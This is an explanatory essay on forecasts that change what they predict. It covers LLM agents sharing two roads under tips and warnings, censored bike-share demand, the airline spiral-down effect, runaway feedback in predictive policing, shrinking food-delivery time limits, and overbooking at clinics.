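Without a report, the agents reacted to their own slow trips. In one run, the split between the two roads went from 21 and 29 agents to 29 and 21. The next day, everyone on the busier road moved to the other one, and only two of the 21 agents already there left it, so 48 agents were on the same road. From then on, nearly the whole group changed roads every morning. The tip worked well because only about half the agents followed it.

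With the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road day after day. The other road was still emptier the next morning, so the agents received the same tip and warning. The tip was correct every time, but the warning was a self-defeating forecast because agents avoided the road it predicted they would fill.

An agent on the crowded road could have saved more than an hour by switching. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road, and its trip would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Yet all ten groups stayed in this pattern when the researchers continued the runs to day 100. In runs with 20 agents, the few that got a fast trip almost always went back to the crowded road the next day.

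The agents also gave a one-sentence reason for each choice. In one run with the warning, 89% of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This is consistent with each agent expecting the others to move, but a generated explanation is not a record of how the model reached its choice.

On day 31, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with travel times, and at least 96% of the agents immediately chose the emptier road and jammed it. The swings then became smaller, and travel times fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

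The same information can have opposite effects on different populations. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated commuters with a simple learning rule, who usually took the road they estimated to be faster. Publishing travel times increased these commuters' travel time from 61 to 91 minutes, because their estimates became more alike than when each commuter relied on private experience. For the language model agents, publishing travel times reduced travel time from 96 to 71 minutes.

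### Average bias and variation over time

If a share p of the agents takes one road, the average travel time that day is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

Let f be the share that chooses the road that was emptier the day before. On any day f equals either p or 1 − p, so it can replace p in the formula. Averaged over many days, the time lost compared with an even split is

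160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f].

The first term measures bias, a lasting tendency to choose or avoid the emptier road. The second measures how much the response varies from day to day.

Without a report, the agents rushed to the emptier road, and bias accounted for 34.1 of the 34.2 minutes lost. With the warning, they avoided that road, but the figures were almost the same. Published travel times led to about 6 minutes of bias and 5 of variation. The tip alone nearly eliminated the bias, at 0.4 minutes, and left about 4 minutes of variation.

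### Warning only some of the agents

Two opposite biases can cancel each other out. Ezaki and colleagues varied how many agents in groups of 20 received the tip and warning, and gave the others only the travel times. The median trip was shortest, at 65 minutes, when 5 agents were warned. It took 71 minutes when none were warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20.

About 69.5% of agents choose the previously emptier road when they see travel times, and about 3.8% when they see the warning. If both groups keep these habits and a share x receives the warning, the overall share is

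0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x,

which equals one half when x is about 0.3. With five of 20 warned, the formula gives 53%, close to an even split.

The formula predicts an average trip of 60.2 minutes for that case, below the 65 the researchers observed, because it leaves out day-to-day variation. It also assumes that the agents in each group behave as they would if everyone had received that group's message.

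To use selective warning, an operator would need to know how each group responds, and the right share to warn would change whenever users moved to a different model. Selective warning was also no better than giving everyone the plain tip, which led to 64-minute trips in the larger groups. Krall and colleagues got a similar result in simulations, where a road network with old information worked best when only some drivers received it.

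### Other wordings and other models

Most changes to the warning made little difference. A stronger version raised travel time to almost 100 minutes, while one of two milder rewordings lowered it to 83. Adding the previous day's travel times to the tip and warning reduced the median from 95 to 86 minutes. Adding them to the tip alone increased the median from 64 to 80 minutes because too many agents then followed the tip.

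The choice of model had a larger effect. The table shows average travel times over five runs with 50 agents. A group counts as frozen if it is very unevenly split, few agents switch, and the same road remains the majority choice for at least ten days.

| Model | Tip | Tip and warning | Frozen groups with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 minutes | 94 minutes | 5 of 5 |
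| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 minutes | 70 minutes | None |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 minutes | 75 minutes | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 minutes | 88 minutes | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 minutes | 83 minutes | None |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 minutes | 78 minutes | None |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92 minutes | 90 minutes | 5 of 5 |

Claude and Gemini agents already avoided the recommended road when they received only the tip. The warning made them avoid it more, which added 11 to 13 minutes, but it also made their behaviour steadier, which saved 5 to 10 minutes.

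Reasoning made the warning less harmful for GPT-5.4 mini, but it didn't help the newer GPT-6 Luna. With its default reasoning, Luna froze in all ten runs, including the five with only the tip. Its agents apparently anticipated the crowd without a warning, since 88% of their stated reasons in one tip-only run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. More reasoning can therefore make agents better or worse at sharing a road.

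Every prompt included a request to consider other drivers' reactions, which may have encouraged this avoidance. The roads were also identical, and agents learned their travel time immediately. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined different models, so it is unclear how much a mixture would help. They repeated tests a few weeks later and got nearly the same results for the warning, but no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

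### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 480 people online and paid them larger bonuses for shorter trips. Half played in twelve groups of 20, of which six received travel times and six received the tip and warning. Both kinds of group stayed near an even split, and trips averaged 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning. Random choices would average 62.0 minutes in a group of this size. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents took 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

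People's habits varied much more than the agents' did. Some participants nearly always took the previously emptier road and others nearly always avoided it, and they mostly kept to their approach throughout the game. On average, participants took that road 51% of the time. With the warning, 98 of 100 agents took it on fewer than one day in ten.

This diversity could explain why the human groups stayed balanced, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. People and agents also received slightly different tasks, because the instructions for people did not ask them to think about how others would react. No human group received the tip without the warning, so the results do not show how the warning affects people.

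The other 240 people shared the roads with AI agents, in 24 groups of 20 players. Everyone received the tip and warning. People knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents in the group | Average trip | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | People choosing the previously emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 65% |
| 10 | 62 minutes | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 83% |
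| 15 | 71 minutes | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 91% |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. They may simply have learned which road was faster, since they were poor at guessing the share of agents. On average they estimated 63% when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

In groups with 15 agents and five people, the people could not have balanced the traffic between the two roads even if they had all cooperated. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents' trips take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, which is close to what happened. The group average of 71 minutes does not show this gap. The people's choices also helped the agents, since trips in groups made up only of agents took 96 minutes. If agents like these chose routes for customers, those customers would have slower trips than people who chose for themselves.

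Use of the roads became more uneven with more agents in all eight sets of groups compared. The researchers' planned test gives a p-value of 0.004 but assumes the eight sets are independent. Some sets shared recruitment periods, and treating those as linked raises the p-value to 0.06 or 0.25, depending on the check. These are the lowest values the checks can produce. The researchers also filled the groups that needed more people first, and completed some groups after seeing earlier results.

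### Other tests of agents sharing scarce capacity

In most other experiments, agents also share scarce capacity badly. Mori and Johnson had three or four agents decide repeatedly whether to use a resource with room for only one or two. Groups of smaller models overloaded it 54% of the time and groups of larger models 73%. Random choices matched to the capacity would overload it only 26–31% of the time. The comparison of model sizes is weak because the runs also differed in other conditions.

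More information about other agents can make congestion worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model play a version of the El Farol game. The group did worse as agents saw more of one another's past choices. In games that rewarded agreement, this information helped or made no difference. They tested only one model and one congestion game.

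Newer models may be better at choosing differently from each other, at least in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single-round games without communicating. Several smaller models came close to the worst possible result in two-player games that reward different choices, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the standard game-theory benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. Most of the smaller models fell below the benchmark in congestion games with four to six agents. The researchers did not test Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in those larger games because of the cost.

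Assigning roles may not be enough to make identical agents choose differently. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents that had to choose different targets never succeeded with randomness turned off, even when one was publicly the leader and another the follower. They did better when each agent first predicted what the others would choose. In the two-road case, however, agents that all expected the others to switch ended up on the same road.

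Some groups do come close to balance. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata and colleagues, 2025), 20 agents could talk to one another, and according to Mori and Johnson, attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025), 40 agents chose between two unequal roads for 20 days. On the first day, all of them took the road that was faster when empty, but after six days they had split 15 to 25, with a 65-minute trip on both roads. Some agents had stayed on their first road out of habit while others tried the alternative, so they didn't all switch at once, whereas the agents without a report in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues did.

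## Learning from data the system itself has shaped

A forecast can go wrong even when nobody reacts to it, because the controller's decisions partly determine what data it can record. A bike-sharing operator sees rentals only at stations that have bikes, and patrol officers discover offences only where their commanders send them. If the controller treats these records as independent evidence of demand or crime, it is partly learning from its own earlier choices. Pagan and colleagues classify this as the model loop.

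### Demand that nobody records

Bike-sharing operators move bikes between stations to match the demand they expect. A station that has run out of bikes records no rentals, no matter how many people come to rent one.

Suppose 4 people want a bike at a station on half of all mornings and 20 on the other half, so average demand is 12. The operator starts by sending 12 bikes. It records 4 rentals on quiet mornings and 12 on busy ones, an average of 8, so it then sends 8 bikes. The average falls to 6, and when the operator sends 6 bikes, it falls to 5. With 5 bikes, 15 of the 20 people on a busy morning find none, but the operator records only 5 rentals and underestimates demand.

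If D is the number of people who want a bike and Sₜ is the stock in round t, the next stock is

Sₜ₊₁ = E[min(D, Sₜ)].

This average cannot exceed Sₜ, and it is below Sₜ if the station sometimes has bikes left over. The forecast therefore keeps falling towards the demand on the quietest morning, which is 4 in the example.

Statisticians call the count on a sold-out morning "censored". It shows that at least 5 people wanted a bike, but not how many more did. The operator can recover some of the missing information by recording when the station ran out. If 20 people arrive evenly over two hours, 5 bikes last half an hour, which works out to 10 rentals an hour, or 20 over the full two hours. The estimate is less reliable if most people arrive early or late.

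Some people who find a bike-share station empty walk to the next one, where their rentals raise the demand forecast. The operator may then send more bikes to the second station, although the demand is at the first. Other people stop checking the first station, so even a count of app searches for it would eventually miss them.

### Airline seats and the spiral-down effect

Airlines have a version of this problem that is harder to correct. They often sell identical seats at a low and a high fare, and reserve a number of seats, called the protection level, for customers who will pay the high fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies how wrong assumptions about customers can make protection levels, high-fare sales and revenue fall from one flight to the next.

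The standard way to set the protection level ℓ is Littlewood's rule. If the low fare is f₂ and the high fare is f₁, the airline chooses ℓ so that

P(D₁ > ℓ) = f₂/f₁,

where D₁ is the demand for high-fare tickets. Selling one more seat cheaply brings in f₂ for certain. Keeping it brings in f₁, but only if high-fare demand exceeds ℓ. At the chosen level, the two options are worth the same.

Littlewood's rule assumes that each customer wants one type of ticket. Many would pay the high fare if they had to but buy the cheap ticket while they can. Suppose a plane has 100 seats and fares of €100 and €200. For every flight, 30 customers want only the high-fare ticket and 60 are flexible. The airline reserves as many seats for the high fare as it sold at that fare on the previous flight, which is the number the rule gives if the airline uses those sales as its forecast of high-fare demand.

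| Flight | Seats protected | Cheap tickets sold | High-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 60 | €15,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 50 | €14,000 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 40 | €13,000 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 30 | €12,000 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 | €12,000 |

Each time the airline lowers the protection level, it puts more cheap tickets on sale. More of the flexible customers buy them, so high-fare sales fall and the airline lowers the level again. From the fifth flight on, the forecast of 30 high-fare sales is exactly right and the protection level stops changing, but the airline earns less than the €18,000 it would have earned by selling no cheap tickets.

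Counting the customers the airline turned away would not help in this example, since every flight had empty seats. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) explain that "demand for high-fare tickets" has no fixed value when customers are flexible, because it depends on which other tickets are on sale. They found that the spiral can occur even if the airline also observes customers who arrive after the plane is full.

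Their own example adds random arrivals. The plane again has 100 seats, and the low fare is 70% of the high one. Customers who want only low-fare tickets arrive first, then flexible customers, then those who want only high-fare tickets, with an average of 50 in each group. The airline's model leaves out the flexible group and assumes 75 customers in each of the other two.

With that model and no updating, the airline would protect 70 seats, when the best number is 95. In the simulation, it started at 100 and adjusted the level after each flight according to high-fare sales. Within 2,000 flights, all ten simulated runs moved towards protecting no seats, the worst possible level. At the given arrival rates, expected revenue equals about 97 high fares with 95 protected seats, but only about 71 with none. The airline therefore made worse decisions by updating from its sales data than it would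 have by keeping its original, mistaken model.

Kleywegt and colleagues used a deliberately simple model and did not use any airline's sales records. They note that some people in the industry already knew of the effect. An airline could avoid it by recording which fares were on sale at each purchase and estimating how customers choose between them. This requires some flights on which cheap tickets sold out or closed early, because only those flights show how many flexible customers will pay more.

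### Predictive patrols as draws from an urn

Police departments that use predictive software send patrols to areas where it forecasts high crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The aim was for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

The urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends its one officer to the corresponding area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The balls thus represent the crime record, and an area with more recorded crime gets more visits.

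Suppose an officer has the same chance of discovering a crime in either area, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first discovery happens in A, A has two of the three balls and receives two thirds of the following visits on average. More visits lead to more discoveries, even though A has no more crime than B. Each area's share of visits eventually settles at a random value. With this starting point, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with more than three quarters of the visits.

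With more balls at the start, the result depends less on chance and more on the old records. A's final share follows a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the initial numbers of balls. If past policing left 60 recorded incidents in A and 40 in B, A's share will usually settle within 10 percentage points of 60%. On average, the software neither amplifies nor corrects the old imbalance. An officer who chose areas by tossing a coin would eventually find that the two have equal crime rates.

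If discovery rates differ between the two areas, the urn model amplifies the difference. Suppose a visit to A leads to a discovery 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. With equal numbers of visits, A gets 47.6% of the new balls. If visits then followed that share, A would get 45.2% of the next ones, and its share would keep falling. Ensign and colleagues showed that the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

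This result describes the very long run. When there are many balls, the number for A grows roughly as the number for B raised to the power 10/11. If both areas start with 100 balls, B will have about 200,000 by the time A has half as many. No police department would reach that point, so the theorem has little bearing on areas with nearly equal crime rates. The process is faster when the rates differ more, or when the software discards old records.

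Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts in Oakland, California, using estimates of daily drug offences. The urn started with 609 balls for one district and 379 for the other, matching past police records, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over the 1,000 simulated days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the first district, which had 56.7% of the estimated offences.

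Incidents reported by residents weaken the loop because they can enter the record no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. This result assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate and that police presence does not affect reporting. The researchers also simulated the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold patrol forecasts. The algorithm still seemed vulnerable to runaway feedback when the data included many reported incidents.

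### Reweighting what patrols discover

The correction requires the department to know how likely it was to send an officer to each area. Suppose it makes 1,000 visits, 900 to A and 100 to B, and 10% of visits in each area uncover an incident. The record then contains 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols its area receives. On average, that leaves 9 incidents in A and 9 in B, so the record correctly shows equal crime rates.

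The department could instead keep all the incidents and divide each area's count by its share of visits, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians use this method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people were more likely than others to be in a sample.

With this correction, both the urn and PredPol's algorithm came close to the correct shares in the simulations, although PredPol's results remained noisy. Departments can apply the correction without access to the software's internal workings, because it changes only the input data. Reported incidents don't need it, because patrols don't determine which of them enter the record.

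Reweighting cannot help if B receives no patrols, because there are no discovered incidents to weight. If B receives 1% of visits, each incident discovered there counts a hundredfold, so a single chance discovery can distort the estimate. Every area therefore needs a reasonable minimum number of visits.

The correction also assumes that officers notice the same share of crime wherever they go. If they search more people per visit in A than in B, they will record more offences per visit in A, and adjusting for the number of visits does not remove that bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail once recorded crime no longer follows the true rate.

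### The Oakland simulation and the objections to it

The urn model builds on a 2016 article by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in the magazine *Significance*. Lum and Isaac fed Oakland's drug crime records into PredPol's published algorithm and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched census data. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary of the article on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), says the article demonstrates how predictive policing software may amplify existing bias.

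Estimated drug use was similar across the city after accounting for population density, but Lum and Isaac found about 200 times more drug arrests in police records for two clusters of neighbourhoods than elsewhere, according to an account by the American Mathematical Society. These neighbourhoods had higher shares of non-white and low-income residents. The Markup (2021) reports that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find additional crime in the areas they targeted, and the algorithm then selected those areas increasingly often.

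The Markup notes that the study did not involve any predictions PredPol had made for a police department. The company said that it did not forecast drug crime. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, a company representative explained that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods, which is close to Lum and Isaac's concern about the data.

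Lum answered several objections in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide a separate estimate of how common it is, and most other offences have no such estimate. Their data included incidents without an arrest as well as arrests, which made the data similar to what PredPol used. One objection was that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. She added that the feedback loop doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of drug use.

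The last reply is correct, but the loop also depends on patrols adding incidents to the data and the software learning from them. This is plausible for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, but less so for burglary, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby. Lum answers that reporting differs between communities, so reports are a biased record as well. That bias is a reason to distrust the forecasts, but it does not by itself create a loop.

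### What the Los Angeles trial can show

The main field evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the day's map came from an algorithm or a police analyst, and officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days with the algorithm's map to arrests on days with the analyst's.

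The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and other days. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes marked on the maps roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

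The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using the times and places of crimes that people had reported, so it did not learn from the additional arrests. If it had, the fact that arrests doubled in the boxes it chose would have looked like proof that its forecasts were right. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if such systems use data on arrests or on offences that police pursue at their discretion.

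The trial compared an algorithm with analysts, whose maps could carry the same bias, so it would not show whether both sent too many officers to minority neighbourhoods. Arrest records also leave out stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest. The Markup describes the work as research by PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the outcome.

The design was also poorly suited to finding a slow feedback loop. The same divisions used both kinds of map, on randomly selected days, so the effects of both entered the same crime records. A loop that gradually distorted those records would affect later maps of both kinds. Researchers could look for such a loop by assigning whole divisions to one method for several years.

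Patrols can also lower recorded crime. At the average amount of patrol time, reported crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, although the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. If patrols deter burglars, sending police where burglary is forecast prevents some of the burglaries predicted, and the recorded rate understates how much crime there would be without patrols. More patrols can therefore raise the recorded rate of offences that police discover while lowering the rate of offences that victims report.

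### How a delivery limit can tighten itself

Food delivery platforms forecast how long an order will take and use the forecast to set the courier's time limit. If couriers lose pay for being late, they have a reason to hurry. The platform then records shorter trips, and a model trained on them predicts that future trips will also be short.

Suppose an unhurried trip takes 40 minutes and the first limit is 45. Traffic is unpredictable, so couriers try to arrive five minutes before the limit. The platform sets each new limit three minutes above the average recorded time. The first average is 40 minutes, so the next limit is 43. Couriers now aim for 38 minutes, which leads to a limit of 41. If they cannot finish the trip in less than 30 minutes, whatever risks they take, the limit keeps falling until it reaches 33.

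If m is the couriers' safety margin and b is the platform's allowance above the average, then

Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ − m + b.

A few minutes' difference in the allowance, b, determines whether the limit tightens. If b is smaller than m, the limit falls until the couriers reach their maximum speed. If the platform instead adds seven minutes, couriers can ride at their normal pace and the limit settles at 47 minutes.

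Nearly every order in this example arrives on time, so the platform's records seem to show that couriers can meet each new limit. The records include how long each trip took, but not the red lights the courier ran to finish it in that time. Couriers who can't keep up may also quit, so the data then comes from the faster ones who remain.

### The investigation of Meituan and Ele.me

The best-known account of shrinking delivery time limits is a 2020 investigation by the Chinese magazine *Renwu* into Meituan and Ele.me, the two companies that dominate food delivery in China. The magazine interviewed couriers, station managers and researchers over six months. Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020) is an English translation.

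A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from one hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. An Ele.me courier in Beijing saw the limit for two kilometres drop from 32 to 30 minutes in October 2019. Across the industry, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

Some freelance couriers lost half their fee if an order was even a minute late, and couriers attached to a station could receive less for every order if their on-time rate fell below 98%. One courier in Shanghai said he rode against the traffic on almost every order, which saved him about five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law.

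These accounts support the first half of the loop, in which couriers break traffic rules to meet the limits. The second half, in which their faster trips lead to shorter limits, is an inference. *Renwu* says that couriers' data help push them to go faster, but it had no access to the models or their training data. The companies refused to let it interview their algorithm teams, and a Meituan engineer called the information a trade secret.

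Some features of the design are better documented. Meituan's engineers had publicly named efficiency, experience and cost as the three measures they optimised. They had also said that they predicted restaurants' preparation times from past orders, and that these predictions were often inaccurate. One courier's screenshot showed Meituan's navigation sending him against the traffic for nearly two kilometres. A video blogger who worked for the company found that it used walking directions, which ignore one-way streets, and based the estimated time on the shortest route. A time limit calculated this way can be too short even if the software learns nothing from couriers who hurry.

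Managers also reduced the limits directly. The station manager received three "speed up" notices from Meituan between 2016 and 2019, so at least part of the reduction was a company decision. *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈* (黃, 2020), a newspaper column by an accounting professor in Hong Kong, gives the growing number of couriers as another cause, but treats machine learning as more important. More couriers can shorten deliveries without anyone riding faster, because a courier is more likely to be near the restaurant.

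Customers also adapted to faster deliveries. One customer in Shanghai used to watch a 45-minute television episode while waiting for his food. Once deliveries usually took about 26 minutes, he called a courier five times when an order took more than 30. Such complaints give a platform a commercial reason to keep delivery time limits short, whatever its model predicts.

Company records could settle whether the loop existed. They would show whether the models learned from completed trips, whether limits dropped further on routes where couriers had been speeding, and which reductions followed a manager's order.

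### Road accidents

The accident figures are alarming, but they don't show how much the limits contributed. According to the Chinese original of the investigation in 人物, Shanghai's traffic police recorded one food courier killed or injured every 2.5 days in the first half of 2017. In Chengdu, police found nearly 10,000 traffic violations by couriers in seven months of 2018, along with 196 accidents and 155 people killed or injured. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents, 9 deaths and 134 injuries in Shanghai for 2017, but these figures include parcel couriers.

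None of these figures gives the accident rate per delivery or shows how it changed as the limits became shorter. The industry was growing quickly, so accidents would probably have increased even if each trip had stayed as safe as before. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied couriers since 2017, told *Renwu* that shorter delivery times were certainly the most important cause. Her judgement draws on contact with nearly a hundred couriers, but it isn't a measurement of risk.

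Better evidence would come from a platform that changed its limits in different cities at different times. Researchers could then compare accidents per million deliveries before and after each change, and use the cities with unchanged limits to account for weather and other trends.

### What the companies and the government changed

Both companies responded within a day of the investigation. Meituan gave couriers eight minutes of flexible time and said it would extend deadlines or stop taking orders in bad weather. Ele.me let customers choose to wait a few minutes longer, which critics saw as shifting the responsibility to customers. Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) attributed the easing of deadlines to media exposure.

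Flexible time could reverse the loop if couriers trusted it. In the example above, eight extra minutes on a 33-minute limit would let them aim for 36 minutes instead of 30. The next limit would be 39, and the one after that 43, at which point they could ride at their normal pace. But if the platform later shortened the limits to offset the extra time, couriers would gain nothing.

*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes a document that seven Chinese government bodies issued in July 2021. They told platforms to set couriers' targets with a "moderate" algorithm that had looser time limits, instead of the "strictest algorithm". A broader regulation on recommendation algorithms also covered systems that assign work, and required platforms, in vague terms, to protect workers' pay and rest.

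The regulation also required the companies to file descriptions of their algorithms in a public register. Meituan said that it calculates four estimates of the delivery time and shows the longest on the order page. Ele.me said that it does not use the minimum delivery time and that couriers can request more time in difficult conditions. An employee at one of the companies told Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

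These filings are the companies' own descriptions and date from 2022 or earlier, so they do not show how the platforms set limits today. Choosing the longest of four estimates adds time, but all four can still fall together if they come from trips on which couriers hurried. Breaking this feedback loop depends on whether the added time is enough for couriers to stop hurrying.

### What is missing in each case

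The cases differ in what the records leave out, and therefore in what the operator would have to observe.

| Case | What the system records | What is missing | What could break the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike station | Rentals | People who found no bike | The time the station ran out, or days with more bikes than usual |
| Airline seats | High-fare sales | What buyers of cheap tickets would otherwise have paid | Sales while cheap tickets are unavailable |
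| Police patrols | Offences that officers discover | Offences in places without a patrol | Some visits to every area, weighted by how often patrols go there |
| Food delivery | The duration of trips under a limit | The duration of a safe and legal trip | Trips on which couriers have no reason to hurry |

The bike operator may already have the data it needs, since rental systems usually log when each bike leaves. A police department can correct its existing records if it knows how likely each visit was and every area had some chance of being visited.

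The airline and the delivery platform have a harder problem. Customers and couriers would have behaved differently under another rule, so even complete records can lack the information the operator needs. If every recorded trip had a tight time limit, reweighting the trips can't show how long couriers take without one. The operator has to relax the rule for some flights or deliveries, preferably chosen at random, and record what happens.

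Each time operators relax the rule, the airline may fly with empty seats, and some customers will wait longer for their food. An operator that judges its software only by short-term revenue or speed will therefore tend to avoid the observations that could show its forecasts are wrong.

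## Who bears the cost: overbooked clinics and remotely controlled homes

A predictive controller can forecast correctly and meet its objective while some of the people it serves fare worse. Sometimes the objective excludes the harm to them, as when a navigation app doesn't account for the residents of cut-through streets. An objective can also combine everyone's results into an average, as when the average travel time in a mixed group didn't show how much slower the AI agents' trips were than people's.

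Both problems occur when clinics overbook appointments and when utilities adjust the thermostats in people's homes.

### Two patients in one slot

A no-show is a patient who misses an appointment without cancelling in time. This leaves the doctor idle and wastes a slot that somebody on the waiting list could have used, so many clinics overbook. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines overbooking as scheduling more patients than there are slots, and double-booking as giving two patients the same slot.

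Suppose each patient has a 40% chance of missing an appointment, independently of the others. If a clinic books one patient per slot, 40% of slots stay empty. If it books two, a slot stays empty only when both patients miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Both patients show up 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and then one of them has to wait.

Double-booking also lets the clinic see more people. If the clinic books one patient into each of 100 slots, 60 come. If it books two into each, 120 come, although the doctor has to see 36 of them late or in overtime. Operators use this increase to justify double-booking, and it also helps patients on the waiting list, who get appointments sooner.

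When a clinic overbooks, only patients who keep their appointments lose time in the waiting room. A patient who comes despite being predicted to stay away may have to wait because of that prediction.

Scheduling software typically minimises a weighted sum:

cost = c_W × patients' waiting time + c_I × doctor's idle time + c_O × overtime.

The weights c_W, c_I and c_O state how much the clinic cares about each. Let q be the chance that a patient misses the appointment, and for simplicity ignore overtime and count only whether a slot is empty and whether somebody waits. A second patient with the same q lowers the chance of an empty slot from q to q², and adds a chance of (1 − q)² that somebody waits. Double-booking lowers the cost if

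q × c_I > (1 − q) × c_W.

If a clinic considers an empty slot twice as bad as making a patient wait, it should double-book patients whose predicted risk of missing the appointment is above one third. Two patients with predicted risks of 32% and 35% are almost equally reliable, but only the second has to share a slot.

### When one group does the waiting

Suppose a clinic has 20 slots a day and books 30 patients, so it double-books ten slots. Twenty patients belong to group A, whose members miss 40% of appointments, and ten belong to group B, whose members miss 20%. If both patients in a double-booked slot come, one of them, chosen at random unless the clinic sets an order, waits 20 minutes. Delays don't carry over to the next slot.

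The table compares three ways of filling the double-booked slots. The waits are averages for patients who attend.

| Who shares a slot | Average wait, group A | Average wait, group B | Empty slots per day | Longest expected wait for any patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only group A | 6.0 minutes | 0 minutes | 3.6 | 6 minutes |
| Patients drawn by lot | 4.5 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 4.4 | 8 minutes |
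| Seven pairs from group A, and three mixed pairs in which the A patient goes first | 4.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 4.0 | 12 minutes |

The first schedule is best for the clinic, but all the patients who wait are in group A. The average wait across all patients is only 3.6 minutes, so a manager who looked at just the average would not notice the difference between the groups.

Giving waiting more weight would not change the clinic's choice. Twenty patients attend on an average day whatever the schedule, so each empty slot means one patient has to wait, and the schedule with the fewest empty slots also has the least total waiting. A larger weight c_W might lead the clinic to double-book fewer slots, but not to share them more equally. Because the objective counts waiting time, only the unequal distribution of waiting is, strictly speaking, a side effect.

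The third schedule nearly equalises the groups, with 0.4 more empty slots a day. But a patient from group B in a mixed pair expects to wait 12 minutes, twice as long as anybody does under the first schedule. Protecting the worst-off group can therefore require a different schedule from protecting the worst-off individual.

### Racial differences in waiting

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. The data covered about 40,000 appointments at an outpatient clinic on the US East Coast, according to Jercich's news article *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*.

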